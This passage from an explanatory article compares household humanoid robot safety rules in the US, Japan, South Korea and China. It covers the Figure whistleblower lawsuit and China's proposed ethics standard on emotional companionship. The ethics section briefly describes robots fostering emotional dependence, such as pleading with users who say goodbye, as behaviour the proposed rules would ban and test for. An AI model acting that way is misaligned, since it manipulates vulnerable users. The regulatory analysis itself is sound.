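The US has no general system for approving household robots before they go on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, can set mandatory rules for particular products, but it has not set one for general-purpose household robots. A company can therefore sell a humanoid without showing the agency any test results. However, makers of products designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger must have them independently tested against the children's safety rules that apply.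 A companion robot like Moxie would need to meet those rules, but a humanoid sold to parents for housework probably would not.

The agency's main powers begin once the robot is on sale. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests its product either has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It should not wait for an injury. If engineers find that an update sometimes makes the robot drop heavy objects near people, the company may already need to report it.

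Most recalls are agreements between the company and the CPSC. If the company refuses, the CPSC can begin proceedings to order it to stop selling the product, warn customers, and provide a repair, replacement or refund. These proceedings can take much longer than a software update, which could correct some defects overnight. But the CPSC would still need to know whether the update worked on every robot.

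Voluntary standards can also delay mandatory ones. US law requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow it. This can save public money and draw on engineers' knowledge. It also gives an industry a reason to write a standard before the government does, so the agency has to check both whether the requirements are strong enough and whether companies follow them.

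The most relevant American text is UL 3300, a consensus standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It covers robots used by consumers and includes requirements for electrical, fire and mechanical hazards. UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit organisation, publishes the standard, and companies such as UL Solutions can test products against it.

A UL 3300 certificate, like an ISO 13482 one, does not prove that an AI-driven robot will make good decisions. Certification of only the battery or charger covers even less.

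State law usually governs injury claims. Courts generally allow a company to use its compliance with industry standards as evidence, though the details differ between states. Compliance is rarely a complete defence. An injured person can also point to a standard the company ignored, but must still prove the rest of the claim.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan has adopted ISO 13482 as a national standard, JIS B 8445, but this does not make it compulsory. Separate laws set requirements for specified electrical products, including some chargers and power supplies. Manufacturers and importers of consumer products must also report serious accidents to the government within ten days of learning about them.

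South Korea also combines voluntary robot standards with compulsory rules for certain electrical products. Since November 2023, it has allowed robots that pass a safety certification to travel on pavements, where they would otherwise face legal restrictions. A government can thus make access to a place depend on a test, but this is harder to do in private homes, because the state does not decide which robots may enter them.

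### What do companies tell buyers?

European buyers can look for a number after the CE mark. It identifies the notified body that took part in the assessment the Machinery Regulation requires. A mark without a number normally means that the manufacturer assessed the product itself. The declaration of conformity should list the laws the manufacturer says it has followed and any harmonised standards it used.

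The makers of well-known humanoids have described safety in very different ways:

| Robot | What the company has emphasised | What that does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1X's NEO | Soft body, low weight and tendon-driven joints | Compliance with a named safety standard, or safe decisions by its learned policy |
| Unitree's G1 | A warning to keep a safe distance from a powerful machine | That the robot is suitable for close contact at home |
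| Figure's Figure 03 | Soft coverings and a battery certified to UN 38.3 | That the complete robot is safe around people |

1X's approach is the most promising of the three because it does not depend on the software, but a family would still need test results to know how hard the robot can hit a child. A useful certificate for NEO would list the standard and its edition, the certifier, the robot version, and whether the assessment covered remote operation and learned behaviour.

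Unitree's warning is honest and would be reasonable advice in a laboratory. But a warning is the last of ISO 12100's protective steps, and it does little to protect a family that shares a small kitchen with the robot.

Figure, an American humanoid robot company, introduced Figure 03 in October 2025 as a robot for homes, but did not put it on general sale at launch. UN 38.3 is a set of tests for transporting lithium batteries safely. The tests matter because a battery fire could kill a family, but they do not cover collisions or the robot's decisions.

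### The Figure lawsuit

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure fired him that September after he repeatedly warned its leaders that its robots were dangerous. According to the complaint, the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and one malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

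Gruendel also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after presenting it to investors. Figure denies the allegations. It said it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit the claims in court. As far as is publicly known, no court has decided whose account is correct, so the complaint does not prove that Figure's robots were unsafe or that the company retaliated against Gruendel.

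The case does show that safety can depend heavily on people inside a company when regulators do not check a robot before sale. Force measurements and a written safety plan can reveal a problem before customers are hurt, but outsiders may never see them. If the law required companies to give an independent assessor their test results, including failed tests, safety would depend less on an employee's willingness to risk a job.

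## How does China's approach to humanoid robot standards differ?

ISO 13482 is voluntary, but China may eventually require robot makers to follow nine standards specific to humanoids, including one on how a robot may treat its owner's feelings. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which both regulates and promotes Chinese manufacturing, asked the public whether it should start work on them.

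### How Chinese standards are made

Three kinds of Chinese standard matter for humanoids:

- **Mandatory national standards** cover matters such as health and safety. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails one.
- **Recommended national standards** are voluntary, like ISO's. In 2018 China adopted the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as one of these, GB/T 36530.
- **Industry standards** are also voluntary. A ministry issues them for its own sector.

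Most of China's national standards are voluntary. In one notice, the Standardization Administration of China assigned 29 mandatory standards to ministries and committees (国家标准委, 2026). In another, it assigned 397 voluntary ("recommended") standards, the seventh such batch of the year (国家标准委, 2026).

Two committees share the work on humanoids. The older one, a national committee on robots, handles recommended national standards. The government approved the first projects to develop such standards for humanoids in spring 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). They cover perception, planning, movement and the handling of objects. The newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker, led the part on handling objects. By August 2026 work had also begun on national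 test methods, according to a headline in the Securities Times.

MIIT set up the other committee to write industry standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. The ministry's plan for the committee listed seven fields where humanoids might work. Home care came last, after factories, logistics, security patrols, disaster rescue, dangerous jobs, and service and entertainment. The committee was to begin with standards companies urgently needed, such as for perception, handling and connections between parts. For standards on homes, safety and ethics, it would start with preliminary research.

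### Who sits on MIIT's committee

The ministry proposed 65 members in November 2025, according to TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025). The final membership is 76. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes each person's employer, so outsiders can count who is there:

| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
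| Robot makers and other companies | 35 |
| Regional humanoid innovation centres run as companies | 5 |
| Universities | 14 |
| The ministry, research institutes and a professional society | 22 |

Xie Shaofeng, an MIIT official, is the chair. The deputy chairs include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, two of China's best-known humanoid makers. The appliance companies Haier and Hisense each have a member, but no consumer organisation, care home or group for older or disabled people does. No foreign company appears by name.

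China's Standardization Law requires such committees to be broadly representative. This one represents the industry broadly, but not the people who will live with the robots. ISO's first working group on personal care robots had much the same weakness, though manufacturers were less prominent in it.

### A hundred standards by 2028

In August 2026, MIIT published a draft guideline for a national system of humanoid standards. It proposed to formulate at least 100 key standards by 2028 and have more than 200 enterprises promote and apply them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The public had 30 days to comment.

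MIIT's draft defined humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms that can carry out complex tasks autonomously. This definition fits a robot like NEO better than ISO's three types of personal care robot do, because it does not depend on one kind of task.

Safety governance is one of the five areas Xinhua lists, alongside testing, key technologies, platforms and applications. The draft also calls for ethical requirements and assessments of social impact. But Xinhua does not report how many of the 100 standards would concern safety, and it describes requirements for only one setting, industry. China could meet the numerical target with standards for things like plugs and file formats, which would not make anyone safer.

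MIIT's industry standards have so far had a similar emphasis. *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026) gives power substations and home-appliance factories as its examples from a batch MIIT proposed in mid-2026. Legs are useful in substations because wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points.

### The proposed ethics standard

The ethics standard is still only a proposed project, although several news reports describe it as a draft. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), MIIT invites objections to the plan to develop nine mandatory standards. People can email a form between 3 and 9 December. If the projects go ahead, the ministry will still have to organise the drafting and then consult on the full text, normally for at least 60 days under Chinese rules.

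The other eight standards would cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the whole machine, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026).

Xinhua's Chinese-language report of 2 December describes the main ethical rules. The public accounts do not explain how anyone would test compliance, so the last two columns of the table below are suggestions.

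| Planned rule | What an inspector could check | What the ministry would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot while it is on | Whether the reminders appear, and how often | How often is enough for a small child or someone with dementia |
| The user must actively confirm intimate physical contact | Whether the robot waits for an answer | Whether washing someone is intimate, and who can agree for a person who cannot |
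| One action turns off the emotional mode | Whether the control works | Which behaviour belongs to the emotional mode |
| The robot must not induce emotional dependence | Whether it pleads with people who say goodbye | What else counts as inducement |
| The robot must limit excessive emotional companionship | How long it talks to someone each day | How much is excessive |

The switch is a clever choice because an inspector can check that a button works without measuring anyone's attachment, the problem that made a clause on emotional dependence so hard to imagine in an ISO standard. The ban on inducing dependence is also partly testable. A laboratory could say goodbye to the robot 300 times in different ways. If the robot never pleaded, the laboratory could be 95% confident that it did so in fewer than about 1% of such conversations, though a software update could change that.

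A standard for "excessive" companionship is much harder to write. A widower who talks to his robot for three hours a day may be avoiding his friends, or he may have no friends left. A daily limit would treat both cases the same. The ministry recognises that companionship can benefit older people, according to Modern Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026), which summarises other outlets' coverage.

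The consent rule could also make care awkward. A robot that helps an older man wash might have to ask his permission every morning. That would be respectful if he can answer, but a person with advanced dementia may not understand the question. The switch for the emotional mode raises a similar problem when a worried daughter wants it off and her father wants it on.

The proposal also covers privacy. Robots would need informed consent to use data and would have to protect privacy automatically in private situations. They would also have to encrypt biometric data, delete stored data on time and destroy any remaining data when the robot is scrapped. If regulators enforced these rules, they could make it harder for pictures of someone on the toilet to end up on social media.

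Each robot would carry a unique, tamper-proof code so that investigators could trace who was responsible for an incident. This would help a family harmed by a robot, but it could also help the authorities track a particular household's robot. That risk depends on who can look up the code and what records they can link to it.

### The companies helping to write it

UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among the drafters, according to Stan. These companies know how their robots behave, and they also have an interest in where the ministry sets the limits.

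UBTech has an especially direct interest in how excessive companionship is defined, because a strict definition could force the company to change a product that customers have already ordered. On 30 June 2026 it launched the U1, a line of lifelike companion robots with a language model for recognising emotions. UBTech described them as emotional companions but "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". China Daily reported more than 13,361 advance orders. Even at the lowest price of 119,800 yuan, those orders would be worth about 1.6 billion yuan, or $235 million.

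Like MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology is worried about attachment to robots. On 30 November it issued ethical guidelines for robot research and development. Under these, developers should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation when robots are meant for children, older people or people with disabilities, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Robots should also have visible markers that identify them and ways for a person to suspend or stop them.

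### How does this compare with ISO?

| | ISO 13482 | China's planned ethics standard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five years for the first edition; more than five so far for the second | 18 months planned |
| Openness | ISO does not list the drafters and sells the text | Some drafters are known, and mandatory standards are free to read |
| Who can object | Experts and national bodies, which also vote | Anyone can comment, but the government decides |
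| Legal force | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Compulsory for products made, sold or imported in China |
| Psychological harm | Mainly stress | Dependence, deception about being human, unwanted intimacy |

This comparison of speed is between China's planned schedule and the time ISO actually took. The 18-month figure comes from AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news digest. If the government approved the project in January 2027 and the drafters kept to that schedule, they would finish in mid-2028. ISO's first working group finished two years later than it expected. But a ministry can set priorities and overrule a reluctant company, so China has a better chance of meeting its deadline.

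A faster schedule will not supply the missing data on children's injuries, which China's mechanical safety standard will need as much as ISO's does.

Ordinary owners have only a weak right to object in both systems. Owners in China can email objections directly to MIIT, whereas those elsewhere normally have to go through a national standards body. But a Chinese consumer group that disagrees with the ministry has no equivalent of ISO's appeals process.

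### China inside ISO and IEC

China also works through the international committees and has been active in ISO's robotics work for over a decade. China led the development of IEC 63310, a voluntary international standard published in February 2025. It covers the performance of robots that help people, especially older people, live independently in connected homes, and was developed in much the same way as ISO 13482.

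ISO's robotics committee now has a working group on humanoid datasets, and its first project began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets*. The planned standard will cover the data that developers use to train, select and evaluate learned models, from planning a dataset to retiring it. It includes requirements for quality, security and privacy, and is intended for industrial, service and medical humanoids. It addresses the source of a learned policy's mistakes more directly than anything in ISO 13482. The public project descriptions do not identify the country that proposed it, so the project alone is not evidence of Chinese influence.

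State-led and committee-led standards can also contribute to each other. Chinese companies could test a requirement under a national standard and then propose it to ISO with results from thousands of robots, much as Japan used its national programme to supply drafts for ISO 13482.

### Consumer protection or industrial policy?

The ethics proposal looks like consumer protection because it would restrict something Chinese companies are already selling. A government that cared only about sales would have little reason to require an off switch for a robot's most marketable feature. The proposal also fits China's wider policy, since the government barred minors from virtual partners earlier in 2026, according to Modern Robotics.

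The EU's AI Act already bans certain harmful kinds of manipulation and generally requires companies to make clear when people are dealing with an AI, so China is not ahead on everything. But the switch and the consent rule are more specific to robots, and no comparable requirement applies to household humanoids in the EU or the United States.

There is a stronger case that the 100 standards are industrial policy. MIIT wants common interfaces and tests so that companies can mass-produce humanoids, and in June it helped launch an initiative to build the capacity to deploy 10,000 of them. It said in July that China had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total. Rules that suit the companies making those models could become the norm for building humanoids.

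A foreign company such as 1X would have to meet China's mandatory standards to sell there. Chinese companies might also find it cheaper to build one version for every country, so a family in Manchester could end up with a robot that has an emotion switch built to meet Chinese standards. Modern Robotics expects some features to spread this way, but no manufacturer has confirmed it.

World Trade Organization rules limit China's freedom to set its own mandatory standards. It has to notify other governments of those that differ from international standards and may significantly affect trade, and it should base them on suitable international standards where these exist, as they do for much of electrical and mechanical safety. There is no established international test for emotional dependence, so China has much more freedom to write its own.

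On present evidence, the wider programme is mainly industrial policy, while the ethics standard is a real attempt to protect people, although the companies it would affect are helping to write it. The full drafts should make this clearer. If those companies' current products would fail the ethics limits, that would be good evidence of consumer protection. Evidence of industrial policy is more likely to appear in the cryptography standard. If it required Chinese algorithms when established international ones would protect owners equally well, foreign companies would have to redesign their robots with little benefit to households.

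Enforcement would be the most convincing evidence of whether the rule exists to help customers or UBTech, though it will take years to appear. It would be hard to argue that the rule existed to help UBTech if regulators made the company change a popular robot because customers were becoming dependent on it. Penalising only foreign robots with the same fault would make it hard to believe that the aim was to help customers.
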